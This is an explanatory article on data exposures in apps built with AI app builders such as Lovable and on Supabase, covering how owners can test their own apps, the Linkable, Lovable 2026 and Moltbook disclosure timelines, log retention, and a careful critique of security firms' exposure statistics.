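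An app that turns away its signed-in users could still seem to work if its pages called the server without passing on the user's sign-in token. The server would then treat every student as signed out and let them in. This is only a guess about this app, but it would explain why such an obvious mistake went unnoticed with so many visitors. Khan thought the error might have come from AI-generated code that wasn't properly reviewed. A human reviewer might well have caught it, and a single request from someone who was signed out would have revealed it.

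Khan reported the findings through Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed the ticket without responding. A spokesperson later said that every Lovable project includes a free security scan before publication, and that developers decide whether to act on the recommendations.

### The owner's check

Owners can look for most of these faults themselves. They should again test on a copy of the app, since some endpoints send emails when called.

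1. List every key the app uses. The clinic has keys for Supabase, the AI service, email reminders and card payments. For each one, note whether it is public or secret, where the app stores it and which part of the app needs it.
2. Look for the secret ones in what the live app sends to the browser. The browser's developer tools can search all the scripts a page has loaded and show the responses it has received. It is enough to search for the first part of a key, and safer than pasting a whole secret key into a chat or an online tool.
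3. List every endpoint, including those of features that nobody uses any more. The platform can produce a list from the code, and the developer tools show which addresses the pages call.
4. Write down who should get an answer from each endpoint, then send each one a request while signed out.

In the second step, the owner can often identify the type of key by how it begins. Supabase's new secret keys begin with `sb_secret_` and its public ones with `sb_publishable_`. The older secret and public keys both begin with the same letters, so the owner has to compare them with the keys in the Supabase dashboard. A search will miss a disguised key, but the developer tools also show where the page sends its requests. If the browser contacts the AI service without going through the clinic's server, some credential for that service must be in the browser.

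Scanners find only some exposed keys, so a clean scan is weak evidence that an app exposes none. Gorijala tested nine scanners on 194 secrets from live apps. The best scanner that only reads code found 36.6%, and the best one that also takes account of the running app found 77.8%. A person found 27 secrets (13.9%) that all nine scanners missed. The apps came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

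The signed-out requests in the fourth step should carry the public key, because a stranger would have it too. Without it, Supabase may reject a request that it would otherwise have answered, and the endpoint will look safer than it is. For the clinic, the results might look like this:

| Endpoint | What a stranger should get | What a stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | The hours | The hours |
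| Email reminders | Refusal | Refusal |
| Chat assistant | Refusal | An answer, at the clinic's expense |
| Staff calendar | Refusal | A login page, with the bookings in the response behind it |
| App settings | The clinic's name and colours | The name, the colours and the key to the email service |

The last three lines are faults. The tester has to read the response itself, because someone who looked only at the screen would see the login page appear as it should and pass the staff calendar.

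Every endpoint needs its own request, even if several seem to share the same protection. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes an app in which the AI model added a key check to a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones without it. Repeating the requests while signed in as an ordinary patient also helps. In Khan's example, the difference between the two sets of responses would have shown that the rule was reversed.

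Some endpoints have to accept requests from callers who never sign in. When a patient pays by card, the payment company notifies the clinic's app by calling one of its endpoints, but it has no patient account to sign in with. If that endpoint accepts any message, a stranger can report a payment that never took place. The endpoint should check that the message came from the payment company, usually by verifying a signature. The Next Web lists the lack of this check among the faults common to all the major platforms. To test for it, the owner sends the endpoint an unsigned payment notice for an invented booking and checks whether the booking is marked as paid.

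## Reporting an exposure, and how long the data stays open

A researcher who doesn't own an app can find the same faults with the same signed-out requests, but cannot fix them. The data stays open until someone who can change the app receives a report and acts on it. In April 2026 Lovable took two hours to close an exposure that researchers had first reported 57 days earlier.

### From faulty code to notice

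Suppose the platform writes a loose policy for the physiotherapist's bookings on 1 March, and the app goes online on 10 March. A researcher finds the open table on 1 July and writes to the clinic on 3 July. The clinic closes the table on 20 July and tells its patients on 1 August. The delay then has five parts:

| Interval | Length | Who knows the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Generation to launch | 9 days | The builder and the platform |
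| Launch to discovery | 113 days | The builder and the platform know the start, and the researcher knows the end |
| Discovery to report | 2 days | The researcher |
| Report to repair | 17 days | The clinic knows both dates, and the researcher knows the first |
| Repair to notice | 12 days | The clinic |

Patients, journalists and other outsiders learn the dates of discovery and report if the researcher publishes them. A public notice has its own date. Outsiders can narrow down the repair date by repeating the request. If the table is open on 15 July and closed on 22 July, the repair happened in between.

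Outsiders can rarely tell when the exposure began. Demir and colleagues could date exposed keys from old snapshots of websites because the keys were in the pages. A snapshot of the clinic's page shows that the app was online, but not what its database would have returned to a stranger. The table may also have become exposed weeks after launch, when the physiotherapist asked for a new feature. The date of discovery is also uncertain, because a thief who found the table in April would have kept quiet.

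### Linkable and the scan of Lovable's showcase

The disclosure that made this kind of exposure widely known began on 20 March 2025. Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, was looking at Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal website. Palmer altered one request and got the site's whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people.

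Palmer reported this the same day in a public reply to Lovable on X. According to Palmer, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and the site. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, checked whether other apps had the same fault. They used Launched, a site where Lovable showcased its customers' projects, and proceeded in three steps:

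1. They altered a request to Launched itself and got the list of every project on it. Lovable's own showcase also lacked row-level security (RLS).
2. A script opened the homepage of each of the 1,645 projects and recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services.
3. The script changed each request to ask for all the data at that endpoint, and noted which endpoints supplied it.

The scan found 303 open endpoints in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those scanned. Some endpoints returned tables of users, transactions or subscriptions. Others were functions that returned keys for services such as Google Maps and Google's AI model Gemini.

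The script scanned only homepages and never signed in. It would have missed tables used only on later pages and tables open to any signed-in user but not to the public, so the true number of exposed projects was probably higher than 170. It is unclear from the statement whether anyone checked the 303 endpoints for data that was meant to be public, so a few of them may have been harmless.

Palmer emailed the results to Lovable on 21 March, named Replit as his employer, and asked when Lovable expected to investigate. Lovable confirmed receipt on 24 March. Palmer reports no further reply.

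On 14 April Daniel Asaria, an engineer at the data company Palantir, said on X that he had "hacked" several of the sites Lovable recommended. Albergotti reports that Asaria found people's debts, home addresses and API keys in 47 minutes. Asaria had found the fault independently, so the evidence for it did not come only from a competitor.

Palmer's side wrote again that day, this time to Supabase as well as Lovable, and said they would publish in 45 days. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately so that the maker can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, and sets a deadline so that the maker cannot delay the repair indefinitely. They described the fault, how to exploit it and what an attacker would gain, and warned that the problem was probably public already, given the posts on X, so keeping the details private for another 45 days offered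 limited protection.

In the same month, Lovable told its users on X that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. It added a security scan on 24 April. Palmer published on 29 May, and the fault received its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities the same day. Lovable disputes that entry.

The dates give these intervals:

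| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in Linkable, 20 March | First email to Lovable, 21 March | 1 |
| First email, 21 March | Confirmation of receipt, 24 March | 3 |
| First email, 21 March | Asaria's post and second letter, 14 April | 24 |
| Second letter, 14 April | Publication, 29 May | 45 |
| First email, 21 March | Publication, 29 May | 69 |

Palmer could not see when each table was first exposed, so the time from launch to discovery is unknown. Lovable launched in November 2024, so an app made on it could have been exposed for at most about four and a half months by the time of the scan. There is also no figure for the time from repair to notice. Palmer wrote on 29 May that Lovable had made no meaningful repair and had not notified users.

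### The retest of Linkable

Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May, 65 days after the discovery. By then a Lovable employee was maintaining the site, and someone had apparently tried to fix the exposure. The data was at a new endpoint, and RLS seemed to work for requests from signed-in users.

Palmer then removed the header that carried the sign-in token. Supabase treated the request as coming from an anonymous visitor, and the whole table was open again. The policies for anonymous visitors were presumably looser than those for signed-in users. Someone who tested the repair only while signed in would have found the table closed.

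The anonymous visitor could also write to the table. Palmer added a record with the payment status "paid" and so bypassed Stripe, which handled Linkable's payments. The record is time-stamped 25 May, a day after the date in Palmer's statement. Linkable lost at most $2, but the same request against the clinic's bookings could mark any treatment as paid.

The letter of 14 April had left out this danger. It rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity, which covers unwanted changes to data, as none. Anyone who ranked repairs by that rating would have looked for tables that strangers could read and might have left the write permissions unchanged.

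The retest also makes the repair hard to date. Linkable's maintainer could have reported in good faith that the table had RLS, and a scan that only checked for RLS would have confirmed this.

### Lovable's public projects in 2026

The following year, Lovable had an exposure on its own servers. A Lovable project has two visibility settings. One controls who can visit the published app, and the other controls who can open the project in Lovable's editor, which shows the source code and the builder's conversation with the AI model.

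In Lovable's early days, anyone could read the code and conversation of a "public" project, and free accounts could not make a project private. Many builders thought "public" meant only that people could visit their app. Lovable closed the conversations and code of public projects to outsiders during 2025, and made new projects private by default that November.

Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) gives this account of what happened next:

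- **3 February 2026:** A change to Lovable's servers undid the protection. Any Lovable user who had the link to a public project could potentially read its code and conversation.
- **22 February:** A researcher reported this through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts reports of security flaws for its clients. Others followed.
- **20 April:** A researcher described the problem in public, and Lovable shipped a fix within two hours.
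- **22 April:** Lovable published its account. It was still reviewing which projects other users had viewed, and planned to contact the owners.

The exposure lasted 76 days, 57 of them after the first report. HackerOne's staff closed the valid reports without passing them to Lovable's security team because Lovable's written guidance still described open conversations in public projects as intended. Lovable accepted responsibility for the outdated guidance and promised to revise it whenever a product change affects access to data.

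The researcher who went public, known on X as @weezerOSINT, dated the first report to 3 March, the basis for the widely quoted figure of 48 days. Lovable dates that report nine days earlier. According to the technology news site The Stack, the researcher compared two projects by the same developer on 20 April. The researcher was denied access to one from that month but could retrieve all the source code of an older one.

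The researcher concluded that Lovable had repaired new projects and left the old ones open. The older projects were open, but the newer one in the comparison may have been inaccessible because new projects had been private by default since November 2025, rather than because of a repair.

Code and conversations can lead a stranger to an app's data, since builders paste error messages and keys into the chat. The Next Web reports that the researcher found Supabase credentials in one user's source code. One affected project was by Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit, and its exposed data contained names, job titles and Stripe customer IDs. The Next Web does not specify whether the credentials were public or secret keys. A public key would have given access to the data only if the database's access policies were too loose.

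Lovable's fix did not revoke any keys, so a builder who had pasted a secret key into a public project still had to replace it.

The figure of two hours also depends on when the public report was made. Lovable dates it to 20 April, but *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) dates the post to 19 April. If that is right, the repair came within about a day of the post, still much less than the 57 days.

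### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that exposed 1.5 million tokens, went through the same sequence in days. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code, though not on an app builder like Lovable. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company's researchers found the open database within minutes, while browsing the site as ordinary visitors. Their timeline shows what happened after that:

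| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open tables |
| 23:29 | The first fix closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | The second fix closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change any post |
| 00:44 | The third fix blocks changes |
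| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one of them with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | The last fix closes the remaining tables |

The repair took just under three hours from the report. Wiz kept checking after the first fix, which had left 4,060 private conversations open, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys. It checked again after the second fix and found that strangers could still rewrite every post. Linkable's partial repair, by contrast, had been in place for an unknown time before Palmer tested it.

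Moltbook had been online for only about three days and was among the most talked-about sites in the AI world. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently, as 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook database let anyone take control of any AI agent*. The report of the fault also reached a maintainer who could change the database that night, without outside staff having to sort it first.

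Researchers found Moltbook quickly because it was famous, but how well known an app is has little to do with how sensitive its data is. The physiotherapist's app has perhaps 200 visitors, all of them patients with no reason to open the developer tools. Palmer found Linkable while looking at a competitor's marketing site, and the scan that followed covered projects Lovable had chosen to showcase. The known delays therefore come mostly from apps that attracted attention. Exposures in less known apps probably go unnoticed for longer, and some of those apps will go offline before anyone examines them.

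### Time open and time to repair

The three cases compare as follows:

| | Lovable apps, 2025 | Lovable's public projects, 2026 | Moltbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure begins | Unknown, November 2024 at the earliest | 3 February | Unknown, about three days before discovery at the earliest |
| First known report | 20 March, in public | 22 February | 31 January |
| Report to repair | More than 65 days for Linkable | 57 days | Just under 3 hours |
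| Work on the repair | Unknown, and incomplete at the retest | About 2 hours | Just under 3 hours |
| Notice to those affected | None by 29 May, according to Palmer | In preparation on 22 April | Not in Wiz's timeline |

In Lovable's 2026 incident, the data was open for 76 days, and the repair took about 0.1% of that time. Repairing twice as fast would have saved an hour. If the report of 22 February had reached Lovable's security team, and the team had acted as quickly as it later did, the data would have been open for 19 days instead of 76.

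This calculation does not apply to the apps in Palmer's scan. They were 170 separate projects, many presumably with different owners, and Lovable probably could not have corrected the policies in all their databases with one change to its servers. Even a prompt and helpful platform would have needed much longer than two hours.

The evidence that publicity works better than private reports is stronger for 2026 than for 2025. Lovable acted in 2026 only after the post on X, but Palmer's first report in 2025 was also a public post, and Linkable was still open 65 days later. Attackers can also learn from a public post where to look. The 2026 post reached people at Lovable, who could close the exposure as soon as they accepted that there was one. A public post naming the clinic's app would reach the physiotherapist too, but it might reach thieves first.

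New exposures kept appearing after the 2025 disclosure. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) reports that the security firm UpGuard published a study of open Supabase databases in September 2026, 18 months after Palmer's first email. Supabase responded that it notifies affected customers when it detects a problem, according to the same article. Another firm, Crissy Field, found passport numbers and private messages in Lovable apps. Its researchers sent only read requests, using the key every visitor gets, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. A scan like this shows that a table is open that day, but not how long it has been open.

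### What is known about misuse

In the letter of 14 April 2025, Palmer's side answered "yes" when asked whether anyone was exploiting the flaw, citing Asaria's post as evidence. Tangermann's *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"* quotes Asaria, who saw it differently: "This isn't a breach story (I reported it)". On a strict definition it was a breach, because Asaria obtained people's data without permission, and so did Palmer. But neither case shows that anyone with bad intentions had accessed the data.

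Palmer, Asaria and Wiz could tell that they had access to a database, but not who had accessed it before them. They would have needed the database host's logs to find out. Only the project's owner and the host can read those logs, which may no longer exist. Supabase keeps logs of database requests for 1 day on its Free plan, 7 days on Pro, 28 on Team and 90 on Enterprise, according to its 2026 price list.

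Under those retention periods, a builder who learned of the fault when Palmer published, on 29 May 2025, would have had logs going back to 28 May on the Free plan, 22 May on Pro, and 1 May on Team, which costs $599 a month. Only Enterprise logs would have reached back to the day Palmer found Linkable, and even those would have covered only part of the time since Lovable's launch.

If an investigation takes a builder over Supabase's monthly allowance for searching log data, log retention becomes even shorter the next month, down to 24 hours on paid plans and one hour on Free, according to *Manage Logs Query usage*. It is safer to save the logs on the day the report arrives. The dashboard exports at most 1,000 rows at a time, so a busy app needs several exports. Paying customers can also have their logs copied continuously to their own storage, but this helps only if they set it up before the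 exposure.

Unauthorized access can be hard to spot even in complete logs. If a stranger copies the booking table, the database's rules allow the request, so the log records it as successful. The request goes to the same address as the app's own requests and uses the same public key. The copying may stand out if one request fetches every row or one caller sends hundreds of requests in a minute, but the builder has to know to look for these signs.

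The builder might instead filter the log by user, but this will not find requests from a stranger who never signed in, because they have no user ID. The filter also does not work on every type of log, and Supabase's *Logs in Studio* warns that an empty result does not prove that the user did nothing. Some kinds of activity are logged only if the owner has turned on recording for them.

In 2026 Lovable was in a better position to check who had read the exposed projects, because strangers had read them through its own servers. Two days after the fix, it was reviewing which projects other users had viewed since 3 February, so it evidently had some records. But in its first public reply, on 20 April, the company had denied that there was a data breach before it had finished checking who had read the projects.

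Closing an exposed database does not undo changes made while it was open. Wiz edited a live Moltbook post to show that it could, and gave the post a title that announced the test. Someone else could have edited posts or votes without announcing it, so Wiz questions the integrity of everything on the site from the time the database was open. In the clinic's table, a false "paid" looks the same as a true one, so the physiotherapist would have to compare each record with the payment company's.

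A builder who hears of no theft has only weak evidence that none happened. Suppose thieves copied the bookings of 20 out of 100 clinics with open tables. Suppose also that only one in ten of those 20 clinics hears of the theft, because a patient who receives a convincing fraudulent email can't trace it to the clinic. Then 98 clinics hear nothing, and 18 of them have had their bookings copied. For a clinic that hears nothing, the chance of a theft has fallen only from 20% to about 18%.

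If the clinics had logs covering the whole exposure, and checking them revealed nine out of ten thefts, only 2 of the 82 clinics with a clean result (about 2%) would have lost their data. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company's statement that it found no evidence of misuse means little unless the company also says which logs it searched and how far back they went.

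## Counting exposed apps and comparing them with other software

That example uses invented numbers because no one knows how many exposed apps have lost data. Researchers have made more progress counting the exposed apps themselves. Palmer found open endpoints in 170 of 1,645 projects in March 2025, and several security companies have since published their own counts, with percentages ranging from about 1% to 98%. Much of that range comes from differences in what each company counted as a problem and what total it divided by.

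### From 159,041 projects to 4,000

Crissy Field, a German security firm, published its count on 2 November 2026 together with the business newspaper Handelsblatt. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, describes a search that ran from December 2025 to September 2026 and narrowed in five steps:

1. The firm collected 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
2. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase.
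3. Of the projects on Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to the browser as the page loaded, before anyone signed in.
4. The firm then sent further read requests with the public key. It found email addresses in 10,560 tables on 7,403 sites.
5. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, looked for privacy-sensitive data. It marked roughly 4,000 apps with a confidence of at least 85%.

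The share of exposed apps depends on which of these numbers goes underneath:

| Finding | Number | Share of all 159,041 projects | Share of the 34,545 on Supabase | Share of the 24,664 that returned records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records returned on loading | 24,664 | 15.5% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Readable email addresses | 7,403 | 4.7% | 21.4% | 30.0% |
| Privacy-sensitive data | About 3,900 | 2.5% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

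The share of Lovable projects that exposed email addresses is 4.7%, 21.4% or 30%, depending on which projects are counted, so someone can accurately cite a low or high figure to make Lovable look safe or unsafe. The 4.7% figure includes simple web pages that have no database to leak. It also counts apps on Lovable's own database, a feature introduced in late 2025, as safe, although Crissy Field did not test them. The 30% figure leaves out the 9,881 Supabase projects that returned nothing on loading. The 21.4% figure is the most relevant to the physiotherapist, whose app keeps its bookings in Supabase.

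Ganglani describes the 15.9% as a share of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, which would be about 5,500 apps. The percentage matches "roughly 4,000" only as a share of the 24,664 apps that returned records, so Ganglani appears to have used the wrong denominator.

Some records are meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu, so the 71.4% is a poor measure of security. Exposing some of the email addresses is probably harmless too. The test counts a tennis club that lists its committee members' email addresses the same as a clinic that leaks its patients'. The classifier removes some of these cases, but it can make mistakes, and it drops apps that it classifies with less than 85% confidence.

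Cybernews reports that one service provider's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records, including nationalities and expiry dates. A lifestyle forum exposed over 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles, and a property management company exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about its tenants.

The sample is large but not representative. Common Crawl stores pages its crawler can find, so it probably lacks most apps whose addresses circulate only among a few patients or colleagues. The sample also covers a tiny share of all projects. According to Cybernews, Lovable reports 1.2 million new projects a week, so its customers start more projects in a day than Crissy Field collected in ten months. Many of the more than 50 million projects Lovable reports may never have gone online, so applying the 4.7% to all of them, which gives over 2 million sites with readable email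 addresses, could overstate the number.

### A table called "users"

For a report published on 25 September 2026, UpGuard searched by database host instead of by app builder, and collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using the host Supabase. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the domains came from BuiltWith, which records the technologies websites use, and from the scripts of sites in Google's Chrome UX Report, which collects data on how websites perform for Chrome users.

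*ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) describes how UpGuard took the database's address and public key from each site's scripts and tried to read a table called "users", a name many apps use. If that table didn't exist, the database's reply sometimes included the name of another one. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables this way.

Dividing 16,326 open databases by 300,000 domains gives 5.4%. Two domains may share one database, and a domain with traces of Supabase in its scripts may no longer have a working database. Either would make the true share of open databases higher than 5.4%.

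The test also misses some open databases. If an app has a well-protected "users" table and an open "bookings" table, the database refuses the request for "users" without suggesting another name. Wiz has published a short script that instead requests a list of all the tables in a database and tries each one.

Some of the readable tables were presumably meant for the public. Antipov reports that UpGuard mostly judged them by their structure and column names and did not download everything. More than half had columns that suggested personal data, or at least 2.7% of the domains. A column called "phone" may be empty or hold made-up numbers from the builder's tests, so UpGuard examined several databases more closely and found real people's data in them.

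A count of databases also leaves out how many people each one exposed. Among those examined more closely, a valet parking service in the north-eastern United States had exposed data on more than 100,000 customers, including number plates, tipping history and staff notes about them. An Indian site for adult content had exposed 65,467 users, an African consulate in France 25,000 people, and a Canadian immigration service nearly 5,000, with 884 passwords in plain text. These four databases held data on about 195,000 people but count as only four of the 16,326.

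### What Red Access's 5,000 apps were

In May 2026 Red Access gave its findings to Axios and WIRED, whose articles give different figures for how many apps exposed sensitive data. Axios reports 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to Futurism's summary, WIRED reported 5,000 apps with "virtually no security or authentication of any kind", of which 40%, or about 2,000, exposed sensitive data.

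If the 40% refers to the 5,000 apps, WIRED's version gives about 2,000 apps with sensitive data. That would be 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, compared with 1.3% in Axios's version.

WIRED's version is more likely to be right because it distinguishes between apps that lack a login and apps that expose private data, while Axios's version does not. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also describes the 5,000 as apps the team identified as publicly accessible. Both versions could describe the same findings if Red Access identified about 5,000 apps without a login that seemed to belong to companies, then found sensitive data in about 2,000 of them. Until the firm publishes its list, 2,000 is the safer number to quote.

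Neither 0.5% nor 40% measures how often apps expose data. PPC Land reports that Red Access searched Google and Bing for the platforms' domains combined with other search terms. People who search this way choose terms that should turn up interesting apps, which raises the share of sensitive apps in the results. But search engines don't list every app, and Red Access presumably left many of the 380,000 assets unopened. Netlify also hosts many websites that programmers wrote themselves.

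The platforms objected that a public app is not necessarily faulty. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Axios that public apps are supposed to be accessible and that their owners can change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to check the claims.

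The objection is fair for the 380,000 but not for all of the smaller group. Axios checked several apps itself and found the internal finances of a Brazilian bank and unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some of the apps it viewed went offline after their owners learned of the exposure. Still, Red Access's examples vary widely in sensitivity, from conversations with patients at a care facility for children to a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium.

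### Counting flaws and counting organisations

Escape's *Methodology* describes an earlier study, from October 2025, by a French-founded maker of security scanners.

The sample includes 4,000 apps from Launched, the showcase that Palmer had scanned. The rest came from other platforms' sites, from Reddit and from Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. The sample is heavily weighted towards Lovable and includes only 449 apps from Create.xyz, 159 from Base44 and fewer from Bolt and Vibe Studio.

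Escape studied 5,600 web apps and found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. The study's larger figure of 14,600 is the number of "assets", which include the servers and programming interfaces behind the apps.

These are counts of flaws, and one app can have many. 2,000 flaws would affect 36% of the 5,600 apps if each was in a different app, but fewer than 4% if each affected app had ten. The 175 instances of personal data came from at most 175 apps, or 3.1% of the total.

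It is also unclear how serious the flaws were. Escape's title calls them "high-impact", while OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances*, a summary on a threat-tracking site, rates them as medium and 98 of them as highly critical.

Escape calls its results a lower bound, and its method partly supports this. It scanned passively, avoiding requests that might damage an app, and kept only findings it could confirm with high confidence. It also left out sites that were recognisably about health or education, where leaks can do the most harm. But the apps came from a public showcase and may be more or less exposed than others, so the results do not set a minimum for apps in general.

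Wiz's one-in-five estimate is a share of organisations, and it has no published sample size. Its wording is also ambiguous. According to the headline, one in five organisations are exposed to risks, but according to the text, one in five are building on these platforms and "inadvertently exposing themselves to risk". Read literally, the text gives the share of organisations that use app builders, which would measure popularity more than security.

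Even on the more alarming reading, the one-in-five figure counts organisations, and the share of apps exposed could be much lower. Suppose each organisation has ten apps, and each app independently has a 2.2% chance of being exposed. The chance that none of an organisation's apps is exposed is 0.978^10, or about 80%. About one organisation in five would then have at least one exposed app, although only about one app in 45 would be exposed.

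### Between 98% and 4% in one sample

Symbiotic Security, another security company, scanned 1,072 apps made by prompting. Its results show how far the definition of a flaw can move the percentage when the sample stays the same:

| What counts | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vulnerability of any kind | 1,046 | 98% |
| A critical or high-severity vulnerability | 313 | 29% |
| A critical vulnerability | 173 | 16% |
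| Tables that anyone with the public key can read | 39 | 3.6% |

The 98% in the company's headline counts vulnerabilities of any kind, which can be quite minor, and a scanner that checks for enough things will find something wrong with almost any website. The 3.6% is for the fault closest to the one Palmer found.

Among critical vulnerabilities, Symbiotic Security reports 172 apps in which a stranger could delete records, but only 39 in which a stranger could read them. It would be strange if more than 130 builders had let strangers delete records but not read them. A likelier explanation is that the scanner counted any deletion attempt that finished without an error as successful. A deletion that row-level security (RLS) blocks also finishes without an error, so the scanner would have counted well-protected tables as open.

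Read requests can mislead in the same way. Wiz's script labels a table "accessible" if the database returns a success code, but a table with RLS on and no policies also returns that code, with an empty list. The script warns about sensitive columns only when it gets at least one row, so a careful user can tell the difference, but counting only the labels would overcount the exposed tables.

Reading an app's code instead of testing the live app can again raise the share of apps counted as exposed. Goldstein examined the code of 50 deployed Lovable apps and reports in *Is Lovable Actually Secure?* that 89% had no row-level security (RLS). The figure cannot be exact, since 44 apps would be 88% and 45 would be 90%. It is also hard to reconcile with the live tests. One possible reason is that RLS is a database setting that an owner can turn on in Supabase's dashboard without changing the code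 Goldstein read.

### Whether the clinic's app would be counted

Suppose the physiotherapist's app is online with an open bookings table that includes patients' email addresses. The front page loads the opening hours from the database, patients have to sign in to see their appointments, and no table is called "users". The companies' methods would treat this app as follows:

- Escape would have left it out because it is about health.
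- Red Access would have found it only if a search engine listed it, and would probably have passed over it because it has a login.
- UpGuard would have found the open table only if the domain was in its lists and the database's reply happened to suggest the name "bookings".
- Crissy Field would have counted it if Common Crawl had stored the page. The opening hours would have shown that the app returned records, and the further requests would have turned up the email addresses.

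An app with 200 visitors may well be missing from all the lists. If a policy let one signed-in patient read another's bookings, none of these companies would have caught it by sending requests with only the public key. Escape tried to have a program register accounts and continue the tests with them, but the other published tests were run without logging in. Such scans therefore undercount private data that other users can read, even when they wrongly count intentionally public data as exposed.

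### How "scanned" became "exposed"

Some news reports presented the number of apps a study started with as the number it found exposed. Digital Magazin's *Vibe Coding*, a German article on Red Access's findings, has the headline "380,000 apps, explosively open" (translated). Its text says that about 5,000 apps had no login and that 40% of those contained sensitive data. A reader who saw only the headline would overestimate the number of apps with sensitive data, about 2,000, by a factor of 190. The article also says the 380,000 apps were scanned, while Axios says only that they were publicly accessible.

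Summaries can also attribute what a single app exposed to a whole group of apps. Ganglani writes in a summary that about 4,000 apps were exposing passport photos and more than 200,000 private messages. In Cybernews's more detailed account, the passport details came from one service provider and the messages from one forum, and there is no mention of passport photos. Most of the 4,000 apps may have exposed something much less serious.

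The Cybernews article also contains a smaller error. Its subheading states that over 7,000 sites handed personal data to anyone who opened them. According to Ganglani, the researchers got the email addresses by sending additional requests, which an ordinary visitor would not do. Strangers could still get the addresses, but a visitor who only opened the page may never have received them.

### Who does the counting

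Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. Escape sells security scanners, and The Next Web reports that it raised $18 million for a product that tests apps automatically, citing the 2,000 vulnerabilities. Wiz's post ends with instructions for customers on finding Lovable apps in its software. Red Access found the apps it reported while investigating unauthorised AI use by its clients' employees. UpGuard, Symbiotic Security and Crissy Field are also security businesses, and Goldstein's post first appeared on a security vendor's site.

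A commercial interest does not make the findings false. Axios confirmed some of Red Access's cases, and anyone with a moderate understanding of the web can repeat Crissy Field's requests, as one of its researchers pointed out. The interest is more likely to affect which number a company puts in the headline, as with Symbiotic Security's 98%, and whether it publishes the denominator. The platforms have the opposite interest, so when Lovable or Base44 says an open app was its owner's choice, that claim deserves the same scrutiny.

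### Whether AI generation raises the rate

Lovable called Crissy Field's findings part of a known, industry-wide problem with how people set up Supabase, according to Cybernews. If that is the whole explanation, hand-coded apps that use Supabase should be exposed about as often as apps made on Lovable.

Programmers made this mistake before app builders existed. In 2018 the mobile security firm Appthority found more than 3,000 phone apps that kept data in open databases on Firebase, a Google service that apps can also reach directly. Gizmodo's *Careless App Developers Leave Millions of Sensitive Medical and Financial Records Exposed* reports that the databases held about 4 million health records and 25 million GPS locations. Appthority blamed the developers, as researchers now blame app builders and AI models. The article doesn't give how many Firebase apps Appthority checked, so the count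 can't be converted to a rate and compared with Lovable's.

Supabase has had the same problem in software made without AI app builders. Hassan (2025), in *How misconfigured Supabase APIs exposed sensitive data across thousands of organizations*, points out that new tables are reachable through the public interface as soon as they are created, no matter who creates them.

UpGuard's study covers Supabase as a whole, but news reports give two different accounts of what it concluded. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that the sites had in common that AI coding agents had created them. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that the researchers stress that the study does not show that all the affected systems were made with AI. Antipov's headline translates as "AI built the app but forgot to close the database" and is followed by a count of over 16,000 such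 cases, which is a stronger claim than Origo's account supports.

Even a count of the AI-made databases among the 16,326 would need something to compare it with. More than 60% of Supabase's new databases are created with AI help, Clubic reports. If AI made no difference to the rate, about 60% of the exposed databases would still be AI-made, and a reporter could truthfully write that AI was behind most of them. If the share among exposed databases were 80%, AI-made databases would be exposed about 2.7 times as often as the others. The calculation is as follows:

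- AI-made databases would account for 80% of the exposures and 60% of all databases, a ratio of 1.33.
- Other databases would account for 20% of the exposures and 40% of all databases, a ratio of 0.5.
- Dividing 1.33 by 0.5 gives about 2.7.

The 80% is invented, and the 60% applies to new databases, while UpGuard's sample also contains older ones. But UpGuard could do this calculation if it found out how a random sample of a few hundred of its open and closed databases were made.

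Supabase's default settings are a plausible reason to expect a higher rate of exposure in AI-built apps. Supabase switches on row-level security by default for tables created in its visual editor, but as of 25 September 2026 it did not do so for tables created by a program, according to Clubic. AI coding agents create tables by program, so they have to add this protection separately. Experienced programmers often create tables by program too, though, so the effect of the default depends more on how a table is created than on whether a person or an AI creates it.

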